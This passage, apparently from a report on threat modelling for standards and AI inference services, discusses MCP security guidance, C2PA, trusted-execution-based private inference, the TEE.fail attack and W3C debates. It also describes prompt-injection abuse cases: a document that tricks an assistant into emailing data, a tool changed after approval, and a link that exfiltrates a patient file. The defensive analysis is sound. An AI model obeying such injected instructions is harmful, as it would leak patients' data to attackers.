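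The status of other rules is less certain. In another attack, a malicious client obtains a login code without the user's consent. One sentence in the specification addresses this, by requiring certain servers to get consent for each new client. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) uses "MUST" to introduce about twenty more details, such as showing the user where the tokens will go. This guide had an address within the specification when Model Context Protocol (2025) announced it as a new page in June 2025. It is now among the tutorials, and a supplier could reasonably doubt whether a "MUST" in a tutorial affects conformance.

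#### When the protocol changes

In July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* still covered session hijacking, in which an attacker obtains the identifier of someone else's session and acts as that person. The new specification, which the Model Context Protocol blog describes as having a "stateless protocol core", then removed sessions. Servers that still need to keep data such as the contents of a shopping cart between requests now issue a *handle*, which the client sends back each time.

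By August the guide had replaced session hijacking with "state handle hijacking", in which the attacker obtains the handle. The main defence is still to check that the handle belongs to the person presenting it, but the advice to make identifiers hard to guess went from "MUST" to "SHOULD". A team that had copied the July list into its threat model would be looking for sessions that no longer exist, and might never check the handles.

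An open Security Interest Group maintains the guide and a shared account of the protocol's attack surface. According to its Model Context Protocol charter, the group examines new threats and passes them to whichever group owns that part of the protocol. It is also responsible for deciding how to treat a tool that changes after approval, as in the WhatsApp example. In July, none of the guide's eight headings covered that threat or a document that tricks the model into using a tool. A hospital that relied on the guide would therefore miss abuse case 1, the posted letter.

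#### The local-server exclusion

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* excludes some attacks between a client and a server that the client starts on the same computer. The maintainers reason that a malicious server, once started, can already run code there. OX Security, a security company, objected. MCP.Directory's *MCP Security 2026* (2026), a secondary source, reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol's architecture. Anthropic updated the security policy, but OX Security said the change "didn't fix anything."

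The maintainers' reasoning is sound for people who know they are installing a program. It is weaker if a configuration file contains a command the user never sees. The guide addresses this case by telling clients that offer one-click installation to display the exact command and ask for approval. Even so, the people who install local servers have to isolate them, and the hospital should assign that job to someone before staff start adding tools.

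### C2PA's separate documents

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for recording where an image, video or other file came from and how it was edited. Software attaches a signed record, the *manifest*, to the file. The signature shows who signed the record and whether it has been changed since, but not whether the file's content is truthful.

C2PA publishes its security considerations in a separate document, which summarizes the protective features, gives advice on practical use, and lists threats and countermeasures. The document is informative (non-normative) and, like OAuth's threat model, leaves readers to judge how likely each threat is. In the first edition, which had the same limits, C2PA expected to keep revising the threat model as technology and threats changed.

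A review on the Shostack + Friends blog points out that the document assumes attackers do not have private signing keys, yet lists an attacker who signs with a stolen key as a threat. The inconsistency matters because analysts usually don't examine a threat they have assumed cannot occur. If the heart clinic signed its letters and the hospital assumed that nobody could steal the clinic's key, a forged dose with a valid signature would be out of scope. Listing the stolen key as a threat at least prompts someone to ask how to cancel it.

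The review also found no separate list of responses, because the defences in such a standard are generally part of the specification itself. Readers then have to search the specification for the threats it counters. A table like the one W3C recommends, with the location of each response, would save them that search.

C2PA examines harms to people in another document. It calls for continuing consultation with the communities the standard is likely to affect, because they may easily recognise harms that developers do not anticipate. To guide the work, C2PA adapted a harms framework from Microsoft and a human rights assessment from the organisation BSR.

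C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions*, an attachment to version 2.4, lists responses to possible harms. One concerns "soft bindings", which help people find a file's manifest after the two have been separated. A soft binding can restore a photograph's history, but it may also lead to an earlier manifest with details that the photographer has since removed. C2PA recommends making the feature optional and telling creators about this trade-off. The photographer can be harmed without anyone stealing a key or breaking a signature, so an analysis of attacks on the signature would probably miss the problem. Some other responses are political, such as lobbying for legislation.

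### Private inference services

Private inference services are designed to hide requests from their own operators, so they would help the hospital with abuse case 7, in which someone at the provider reads the prompts.

Many of these services use a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose memory even the operating system cannot read. The hardware signs an attestation of the software running there. The user's device checks the signature, compares the software with the expected version, and only then sends a prompt that only the TEE can decrypt.

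#### Apple's promise

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle requests that need larger models than its devices can run. Apple set out to bring the security of its devices to the cloud because, according to its *Private Cloud Compute*, the traditional approach to cloud security was not "a viable starting point". Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) quotes the central requirement that the service use personal data only to fulfil the user's request and not retain it.

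Apple also promises that privileged access does not let anyone bypass these protections. Apple says it left out remote shells and interactive debugging because such open-ended access would give attackers many ways to undermine the system (quoted in Gruber, 2024). Omitting these tools is a stronger protection than a rule against reading prompts, because administrators cannot misuse tools the system doesn't include. Trail of Bits, a security company that has demonstrated attacks on machine-learning software, considered the design far better than many existing ones, though "not without flaws".

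Another aim in ConductAtlas' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Security Guide* is that nobody can target particular users without trying to compromise the entire system. Someone who corrupted a single server would then get whichever requests happened to arrive there, not those of a chosen politician. This aim does not cover an attacker who does compromise the entire system.

Apple's security guide has a chapter on anticipated attacks. In August 2026, ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents, also listed a dedicated component that decodes images and video separately from the software that uses them. An attacker who used a malicious picture to exploit a flaw in the decoder would therefore still have to get past a second barrier.

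#### Three parties that distrust each other

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes design principles, not a service customers can buy. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Trusted VMs* describes the technology as something the company is still researching and building.

The paper describes three parties: the owner of the data, the owner of the model, and the company that runs the computers. Each party treats the other two as attackers, and the attacker may control everything outside the TEE. The hospital no longer has to assume that the provider is honest, only that the hardware works and the software inside the TEE does what it should, which is a much weaker assumption.

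The hospital can confirm the second part only if it can inspect that software, for example to see whether it saves prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the ability to inspect it as beneficial but optional. Without it, the hospital still has to trust the model's owner. A provider could therefore truthfully advertise "confidential computing" to customers who cannot check what happens to their prompts inside the TEE.

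Inspecting the source code is not enough, because whoever builds the program could add a function that reveals data. One solution is a *reproducible build*, in which each party compiles the same source code and checks that the results are identical.

The paper does not cover training, backups of the weights, or the security of connections between accelerators, the processors that run the model. Leaving out these connections is a significant omission for large models, which need several accelerators at once. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish "introduced" risks, which come from how a team builds its service, from "systemic" risks, which come from the components it relies on. Physical attacks on the hardware are systemic, and the paper says some systemic risks may be out of scope.

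Commercial documents differ in what they exclude. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers administrators who try to read protected memory. It excludes vulnerable inference code inside the protected area and applications that log their own prompts. The flaw from the fuzzing study that mixed values from different requests could therefore still occur on hardware that works correctly. *Security Model*, from the model developer Cohere, describes a protected service and lists four remaining risks: side channels, deep physical access, the timing and size of traffic, and availability, since the infrastructure operator can still switch the machine off.

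| | MCP | C2PA | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Pattern Labs and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Mainly access tokens, users' data and their computers | The record of a file's origin; people, in the harms document | Requests and personal data | Prompts, replies and the model |
| Assumed attackers | Malicious clients and servers, and thieves with stolen tokens | People without signing keys, with one listed exception | Outsiders and Apple's own staff | Anyone outside the TEE, including the other two parties |
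| Exclusions | Some attacks between a client and a local server | Ratings of likelihood | The targeting promise does not cover a compromise of the entire system | Training, backups, links between accelerators and possibly physical attacks |
| Attacks | Eight headings in July 2026 | Threats with countermeasures | A chapter on anticipated attacks | Systemic and introduced risks |
| Where the text is | Duties in the specification, attacks in a guide | Separate informative documents | A security guide | A design paper |
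| Updates | As the protocol changes, through an open group | With editions of the standard | Apple revises the guide | Version 1.0 dates from June 2025 |

The documents protect different assets, so one cannot replace another. A supplier could follow every MCP rule on tokens while its own staff read the hospital's emails, and a private inference service could keep the emails secret while its model followed an attacker's instructions in a letter.

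### Testing an exclusion: physical attacks

A company that runs a data centre can open its own servers. If a service promises to keep that company out but excludes physical attacks from its threat model, it excludes attacks that the company is well placed to carry out.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs). Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* explains that TEEs are supposed to reduce the trust people place in remote servers they do not control. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, the researchers inserted a small piece of hardware between a server's memory and the motherboard.

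Particle News' *Researchers Unveil TEE.fail, a Low-Cost DDR5 Bus Attack*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that the equipment costs under $1,000. The attack requires physical access and sometimes changes to low-level system software. The researchers recovered secret keys, including Intel hardware's attestation keys, and forged attestations for Intel and NVIDIA products. They reported no evidence of the method being used outside research.

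The earlier attacks WireTap and Battering RAM worked only with older DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail works with DDR5 and so affects the latest protections from Intel and AMD. NVIDIA's protection for graphics processors depends on those products, and the researchers showed that its attestation fails too.

A forged attestation can do more damage than a leak from one server. With a stolen key, an attacker can run software on an unprotected machine and present the machine as protected. The hospital's application would find the signature valid and send the letters, because nothing in the attestation would reveal the deception.

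#### The chip makers' reply

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, its protection for virtual machines. Intel (2025) said the research did not change its earlier statement that such attacks were out of scope.

The chip makers' position is reasonable, because they cannot guard their customers' buildings, and AMD pointed to an exclusion for physical attacks in its own technical paper, which customers could have read. But the exclusion leaves a gap when a private inference service depends on the chip. The chip maker leaves physical security to whoever runs the server, while the service tells its users that they need not trust whoever runs the server. The chip maker's and the service's documents can both be accurate and still leave nobody responsible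 for a physical attack. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* criticises exaggerated promises and misconceptions among the companies that use these chips.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote a more modest goal from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, which is to reduce the operator's access until exploiting it is "not an economically or logically viable attack". The TEE.fail attack costs under $1,000, too little to deter anyone who wants medical files or a valuable model. RAND's weakest attacker, OC1, could afford it but starts without access to the building. The remaining protection comes from locks, cameras and staff vetting. These can stop a dishonest technician, but the operator controls them and could let its own people in.

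Four months before TEE.fail, Pattern Labs and Anthropic listed physical attacks and forged attestations as systemic risks. They also noted that RAND requires a TEE with protection against physical attacks for models that need its two highest security levels. A developer cannot meet that requirement just by buying chips whose makers exclude such attacks from their threat models.

#### What it changes for a service

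The danger depends partly on whose attestations a service accepts. If it accepts any genuine chip, an attacker could buy a suitable server, extract its key at home and join the service. Accepting only particular machines in guarded buildings is probably much safer against outsiders, because they would have to reach one of those machines. It protects less against the operator, who owns the machines and may also keep the list of accepted ones.

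TEE.fail's published results concern hardware from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, so they do not show whether Apple's promises hold. If someone found a comparable weakness in Apple's hardware, Apple's aim of preventing targeted attacks would still be valuable, because an attacker would have to open many servers to have a good chance of catching one person's request.

Cohere warns its customers that deep physical access is a remaining risk, but its examples are power or electromagnetic analysis and invasive probing of a chip, which sound like work for a specialised laboratory. A customer who read only those examples could easily underestimate what someone can do with cheap equipment and an afternoon alone with the server.

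If the hospital moved to a private inference service, it should keep "reduce, then accept" as its response to abuse case 7, because someone could still read prompts by opening a server or using a stolen attestation key. The move would be worthwhile because a curious administrator could no longer read prompts from a desk. Before a manager signs the acceptance, the hospital should ask who can physically reach the machines and how quickly the provider can stop its customers' software from trusting a stolen key.

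## Should the threat model be in the standard or in a separate document?

On 24 March 2026, Manu Sporny asked W3C's security and privacy groups where a threat model should go. He was about to move several specifications for digital credentials onto W3C's formal standards track, and each needed Security Considerations and Privacy Considerations sections. He wanted to replace both with a single "Threat Model" section, because he expected the two sections to repeat much of the threat model's content. He wrote that the worst outcome would be having to write all three.

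### The exchange at W3C

Simone Onofri (2026), who works on security at W3C, answered that a specification has to keep both sections, but the group may decide where the threat model goes. Sporny then proposed keeping the two headings but moving all their content into the threat model.

Onofri instead preferred to publish the threat model as a Group Note, which a group can update more easily than a finished standard (a "Recommendation", in W3C's terms). The specification would explain what the group had done about each threat. In response to the worry about triple work, he argued that security and privacy reviewers could share one diagram, since both need the same description of how the system operates and spend most of their time working that out. The threat model would cover security threats and privacy threats in separate parts.

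Tom Jones (2026) objected that this seemed to assume people could know the final word on threats when they wrote the specification, which he called "demonstrably false". He suggested attaching an analysis to the standard and updating the analysis separately, and later said he would like yearly updates. Sporny replied that most W3C specifications already have a "maintenance mode" for such updates. He argued that a document outside the specification would need extra procedure, so people would not update it.

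Joe Andrieu (2026) agreed with Jones that nobody has the final word, and said that a threat model only discloses what a specification's authors understood when they wrote it. But he liked the idea of an analysis that keeps growing. He proposed a W3C registry, a published table that people can add to under fixed rules, so that new threats and responses could go in after the authors had finished.

All four wanted the authors' reasoning to be public, and none expected it to be final. They mainly disagreed about which arrangement people would keep up to date.

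In April, the group working on VCALM, one of the credential specifications, planned a dedicated directory for threat models in the repositories that hold its specifications, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] VCWG VCALM 2026-04-14* (2026). W3C has since drafted a separate threat model for VCALM. Its diagram omits storage because the specification does not define how a service communicates with its storage. The draft leaves that analysis to whoever designs those interfaces.

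### Four arrangements

The exchange suggests three places for a threat model: inside the standard, in a separate document with an index of the threats in the standard itself, or in a registry. A standard can also require each implementer to write its own threat model, as ETSI's baseline for AI does.

| | All inside | Separate document, index inside | Registry | Duty on each implementer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
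| Binding force | Possible, but threat sections are often informative | Only the standard binds | None | Implementers must write an analysis but choose its content |
| Updating | Slow once the standard is final | Fast for the analysis, slow for requirements | Fast, one row at a time | Whenever the product changes |
| Length | Lengthens the standard | Room for detail | Grows without limit | Only what applies to one product |
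| Reuse | Related standards repeat the same text | Several standards can share one analysis | Several standards can refer to the same rows | Little |
| Review | One document to read | Two documents, with an index as a guide | Hard without a diagram | Each assessor starts again |
| Drift | No second document to contradict, but the text may age | The main weakness | Rows may describe old editions | The analysis may lag behind the product |
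| Help to attackers | Little | A little more, because of the detail | Some, if a row appears before a fix | Most, because it describes one real system |

Placing a threat model inside the standard does not make it binding. W3C's *Digital Credentials* (2026) is a draft that would let a website request a credential, such as a driving licence, stored on a visitor's phone. Its Security Considerations section is informative (non-binding) and names two threats. In one, a malicious site tries to request a licence through a frame embedded in someone else's page. The section links this threat to a binding rule elsewhere in the draft, which requires the browser to refuse such a request unless the surrounding page has given permission. The rule would still bind browsers if the threat were described in a separate document.

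Threat models can be long, and several specifications can share one, which favours a separate document. According to W3C slides (2026), a threat model for the same interface and the layers around it has 14 threats and 25 mitigations, and a broader one covers security, privacy and social harms. Several credential specifications can refer to W3C's *Threat Model for Decentralized Credentials* instead of each describing how issuers, wallets and verifiers might misbehave. W3C's draft *Threat Model for the Web* (2026) is meant for reviewers to apply to new and changed specifications of every kind.

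A registry is the easiest option to update. W3C (2021) created a separate publication track for registries, and Singer's goal in *Registries* was to make them easy to manage incrementally once set up. In one W3C template, the responsible group maintains the registry, and W3C's staff take over if that group closes. This would solve the common problem of old standards having nobody left to maintain them.

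But listing threats in a registry has two drawbacks. The first is that a registry cannot impose requirements. Singer's rules keep every requirement that affects implementations in the specification, and draft process text from W3C calls a registry "purely documentational". Adding a row therefore cannot make a product non-conforming overnight, which is fair to manufacturers, but an attack could also be listed for years without anyone acting on it. OAuth's separate threat model had a similar problem, since developers left known weaknesses unfixed.

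The second drawback is that Singer expects the rows to be essentially independent, and threats often are not. The hospital responds to abuse case 1 by allowing email only to addresses on file, but the former partner's address in case 9 is on file. Someone who read only the row for case 1 might conclude that the list of addresses was safe.

Requiring implementers to analyze threats to their own systems brings in facts that no standards body has, such as whether a hospital's patients and staff share one account with the model provider. W3C expects implementers to extend a group's threat model with this kind of analysis and lets them decide whether to publish the result. A requirement to analyze threats is a weak guarantee on its own, because a poor analysis can satisfy it.

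### The Vibration API

Onofri used the Vibration API, which lets a web page vibrate a visitor's phone, as an example of a standard whose threat model needed updating. Its history is useful because the abuse, the warnings and the changes to the standard are all on record.

In January 2014, before the standard for the HTML5 vibrate API was final, the blogger Terence Eden described how criminals could use the API (shkspr.mobi's *malicious use of the html5 vibrate api* (2014)). A page could vibrate the phone while showing a fake system alert, or imitate an incoming call to get the user to dial a premium-rate number. Advertisers could also use vibration to get attention. A developer who had worked on the feature for Chrome replied that users could close the page, and that if abuse became common, "then we'll have more data". Almost two years later, another reader reported full-screen adverts that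 vibrated the phone and claimed it was infected.

The version of the Vibration API that W3C (2014) proposed as a standard in December 2014 had no security or privacy section, although it did include a note that a very long vibration could amount to a denial-of-service attack on the user. In July 2016, Bentham's Gaze's *Analyzing privacy aspects of the W3C Vibration API* (2016) examined what information a web page could get by making a phone vibrate and reading its motion sensors. The next month, W3C (2016) published an edition with a new section on this kind of risk. Tiny manufacturing flaws in the sensors can identify a phone, so a site could use vibration to help track its owner. The section did not mention adverts, fake alerts or fake calls.

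Browser makers dealt with the abuse themselves. An implementation report from W3C describes it as widespread and lists the responses:

- Chrome 55 blocked vibration requests from frames that belong to other sites, which many adverts use.
- Chrome 60 ignored requests until the user had interacted with the page.
- Firefox turned vibration off on Android in July 2020 and removed the feature from its desktop version in August 2024.
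- Safari never supported it.

In June 2024, a participant in the group's discussion looked through a sample of sites that used the feature and found no use that wasn't problematic or abusive. In a comment quoted by egirard (2024), the same person guessed that Chrome blocked about 99 percent of them. That October, Thomson (2024) reported the concerns of W3C's architecture group, including that the security and privacy section still did not treat annoyance as a problem.

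The formal standard has hardly changed. The 2016 edition predates the W3C procedure for amending a finished standard, according to W3C's *Team report on Vibration API (Second Edition) Specification as Obsolete Recommendation* (2025), so the group had to start a new version from an earlier stage. W3C tried to mark the 2016 edition as obsolete, but a member objected. In August 2025 a W3C council upheld the objection, so the edition kept its status (Le Hégaret, in *Vibration API (Second Edition) Specification as Obsolete Recommendation*).

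The draft of W3C's *Vibration API* (2026) requires browsers to refuse vibration requests until the user has interacted with the page, limits each vibration to ten seconds, and recommends a cap on the number of requests. W3C does not expect the draft to become a standard in its current form, so a developer who follows the finished standard today could still build the version that scammers used.

This history partly supports Jones, because a final text went unrepaired for about ten years. It is weaker evidence against Sporny's maintenance mode, since groups can now amend newer standards in place. The delay also doesn't fully explain why the abuse was missing from the standard. Eden had described it a year before the first edition became final, so that edition could have included it.

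A registry would have let someone add "page imitates a phone call" in 2015 without reopening the standard, and other browser makers would have had a warning where they would look for it. But the warning would not have stopped the adverts. Browsers had to refuse the request, and the standard needed a new requirement so that all of them would.

The case is also some evidence against the worry that a published list helps attackers, because scammers used these abuses even though the standard did not list them. Eden's post included working code for the fake call, but there is no evidence that any scammer read it, and people who already made fake alerts would have needed little help to think of adding a buzz. However, this is only one case, and the abuse was unusually obvious. Delaying publication until providers have a fix might make more sense for an attack that takes months of research to find,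 such as recovering prompts from a shared cache.

### What has to stay fixed

The disagreement is easier to resolve if the threat model is divided into the parts that determine what a claim of conformance means and the parts that help people understand attacks.

Suppose a company says that its assistant conforms to the 2027 edition of a standard. This means that the assistant meets the requirements, and that these protect against the attacks in scope as long as the assumptions hold. Suppose also that the assumptions are in a separate document, and that one of them is that the model provider is honest. If the editors delete that assumption in 2028, the company's claim now seems to cover attacks by a dishonest provider, even though the assistant has not changed. If they add an exclusion for shared caches, every existing claim becomes weaker without any customer hearing about it.

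Assumptions and exclusions belong in the dated text that a standards body approves. Common Criteria already handles assumptions this way. Buyers should also see them alongside the security claim, because a customer of a private inference service could easily miss a chip maker's exclusion of physical attacks.

Putting an assumption in the standard does not by itself oblige anyone to mention it, because an assumption is not a requirement. The standard can fix this by adding one sentence that requires every claim of conformance to name the edition and list that edition's assumptions and exclusions.

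Descriptions of abuse go out of date much faster, as CAISI's new attacks and the changes to the Model Context Protocol's guide showed. If a standard's binding text described particular attacks in detail, a supplier could block exactly those attacks and claim to have met its obligations. Editors can correct a description in a separate document without changing who conforms to the standard.

The name of an abuse case stays accurate longer than its details. For example, "An outside document triggers an email" still applies when attackers change their wording. An index of names can therefore stay in the standard for years while the descriptions change.

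Assumptions in the standard can also turn out to be false. *Whisper Leak*, for example, showed that encryption can fail to hide the topic of a conversation, so a standard that assumed otherwise would be wrong until its next edition. That delay is a drawback, but a new assumption should need the same approval as a new requirement because it changes what every supplier is promising. In the meantime, the editors can put a warning in the separate document.

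### Keeping two documents in step

The strongest reason for keeping the threat model in the standard is that separate documents become inconsistent over time. Onofri acknowledged this and wrote that W3C still had to find a good way to synchronise them, preferably an automatic one that would not overload the groups.

In November 2025, Onofri and two colleagues presented a draft of the Security Considerations section for *Digital Credentials* and directed discussion of threats from the wider ecosystem to a separate document. The specification was still supposed to list the threats it excluded, but in the April 2026 draft that list read only "To be written". A reader would need that list most to understand a claim of conformance. The specification was still a draft, so its editors may well complete the list, but the longer analysis was clearly further along than the summary.

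A single document can also become inconsistent. The 2026 draft of the Vibration API adds a rule against vibration before the user has interacted with the web page, but the draft's security section, only a page away from the rule, still doesn't describe the fake alerts and calls that make the rule useful.

Three measures would reduce the problem:

1. *Keep both documents in the same repository.* An editor can then change a requirement and its explanation in one step, and a reviewer can see if one of them is missing. The VCALM group's directory would allow this. It also weakens Sporny's objection about extra procedure, at least for drafts, although W3C would still have to publish two documents.
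2. *Give each threat a permanent number and let software compare the lists.* The software would report any number that appears in only one document or has two meanings. It would have caught the duplicated response numbers in W3C's own example.
3. *Compare the documents before each new edition.* Software can establish that threat 5 appears in both, but a person has to read them to see whether they still describe the same threat.

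For a small specification, keeping the threat model in a separate document is probably more trouble than it is worth. In April, Sporny quoted a recommendation to start with a separate threat model and fold it into the specification if it stays small and self-contained. W3C settled on much the same rule in June. A protocol with four threats can list them all on one page without numbering software.

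### Sorting the hospital's threat model

An inference system is not small in this sense. Suppose a standards body writes a standard for inference systems that read outside documents and send messages, and the hospital wants its assistant to conform.

The normative text would contain the assumptions:

- The operator checks people's identity before giving them a login.
- Staff who enter addresses on a record are careful and honest.
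- The model provider uses prompts only to answer them.

It would also contain the exclusions. W3C advises groups to record, where they know it, who is expected to deal with a threat that they exclude, so each one names somebody:

- Attacks on the model's training, which the provider handles.
- Physical attacks on the provider's machines, which the operator covers in its contract.
- Harm to people who cannot use the assistant, which the operator prevents by offering another way to get help. At the hospital, this is the telephone line.

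The operator would have to write its own threat model for the whole system, answering every entry in the index. Any claim that the system conforms would have to list the edition, the assumptions and the exclusions.

Each of the ten abuse cases would be divided among four places. The numbers in the table below match the hospital's abuse cases. The first two columns are in the standard. The third column gives only the remaining threat, but the separate document would contain the full case, with its actor, steps, remaining threat and test. The last column gives an example of what people might add to the registry.

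| Index entry | Requirement | Remaining threat, in the separate document | Possible registry entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside document triggers a message | Messages go only to addresses on the record | An insurer on the record sends the document | Instructions hidden in scanned images |
| 2. Forged document changes a critical value | Software compares the value with the official record | The record lacks a new prescription | A series of forged clinic letters |
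| 3. User reads another person's file | Searches cover only files the user may open | Someone misfiled a letter | A search product that ignores permissions |
| 4. Authorised user collects files | The operator compares lookups with each user's work | An employee copies files from their own ward | A pattern from a real case |
| 5. Reply times reveal questions | Patients do not share cached text with other users | Staff time one another's questions | A newly discovered signal, such as usage figures |
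| 6. Another customer stalls the engine | Staff can reach records without the model | Answers are still late | Engine settings that cause stalls |
| 7. Someone at the provider reads prompts | Prompts contain only the text that the task needs | A rare disease identifies a patient | An attack on protected hardware |
| 8. Approver denies an approval | Each approval identifies one person, and a second store keeps a copy | Someone borrows a badge | A product that overwrites its log |
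| 9. User writes in the operator's name | Only groups that need the message tool have it | A patient copies the wording into a private email | A scam that recipients reported |
| 10. Routine message reveals a secret | Routine messages have fixed wording | An employer learns of the hospital visit | A template that named a clinic |

The standard assumes that the provider is honest, and Case 7 is included because that assumption could be false. The requirement to shorten prompts limits the damage but does not prevent it, so the hospital still needs a manager to accept the remaining risk.

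The requirements for cases 4 and 10 would probably be controversial. A small clinic might struggle to compare every lookup with its staff's work, and some operators would dislike fixed wording. If the standards body weakened either requirement to a recommendation, it should keep the index entry. The hospital would still have to explain in its own threat model what it does about the employee who collects files.

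The hospital could publish its abuse cases and responses but show some details only to assessors, such as how many lookups lead a supervisor to question an employee. An employee who knew that number could stay just below it.

### Who updates each part, and when

| Part | Who updates it | What triggers an update |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions, exclusions and requirements | The standards group, by vote, in a new edition | An assumption proves false, or an attack in scope works against a conforming system |
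| Index | The standard's editors, without a vote | The separate document gains, loses or renames a case |
| Separate document | Editors from the same group | The system diagram changes, a registry entry fits no existing case, or a year has passed |
| Registry | A named custodian, or the standards body's staff if the group closes | Anyone reports a new attack or incident |
| The hospital's own threat model | The hospital | A new tool, provider or setting, an incident, or a new index entry |

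The editors can change the index without a vote because it contains only names. But each operator has to respond to a new name, so the standard should give operators a period, such as six months, to do so.

Most reports would change only the registry. If someone hid an instruction in a scanned letterhead, the custodian would add a row under case 1, and the editors would check whether the rule on addresses still stopped the email. If it did, the requirements would not need to change.

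A different report might lead to a new requirement. Suppose an attacker discovers that the assistant can put a link in an approved email, and that opening the link sends part of the patient's file to the attacker's website. The system still conforms to the standard, because the message goes to an address on the record and a nurse has approved it. The custodian adds a row, the editors write an eleventh case, and the index gains the entry "11. Link in a message sends data out", with a note that the current edition has no requirement against it. The group then starts work on a requirement for the next edition.

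During that time, suppliers could truthfully claim to conform to a standard with a known gap. Jones complained that developers cannot easily find the defects in an older specification while a new one is in progress. The note in the index would show them the gap, and a hospital could ask its supplier to block links straight away.

The custodian also needs rules for disagreements. Andrieu describes a threat model as self-disclosure, which fits a document that the authors write themselves, but an outsider's entry may embarrass them or their employers. The registry should record who reported each threat and whether the group agrees. The group should not be able to remove an entry just because it disagrees.

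The group should also have a deadline, perhaps 90 days, to decide whether a new entry calls for a new requirement and to publish its reasons. Without a deadline, the registry could collect accurate warnings while the standard stayed unchanged, much as the Vibration API did.
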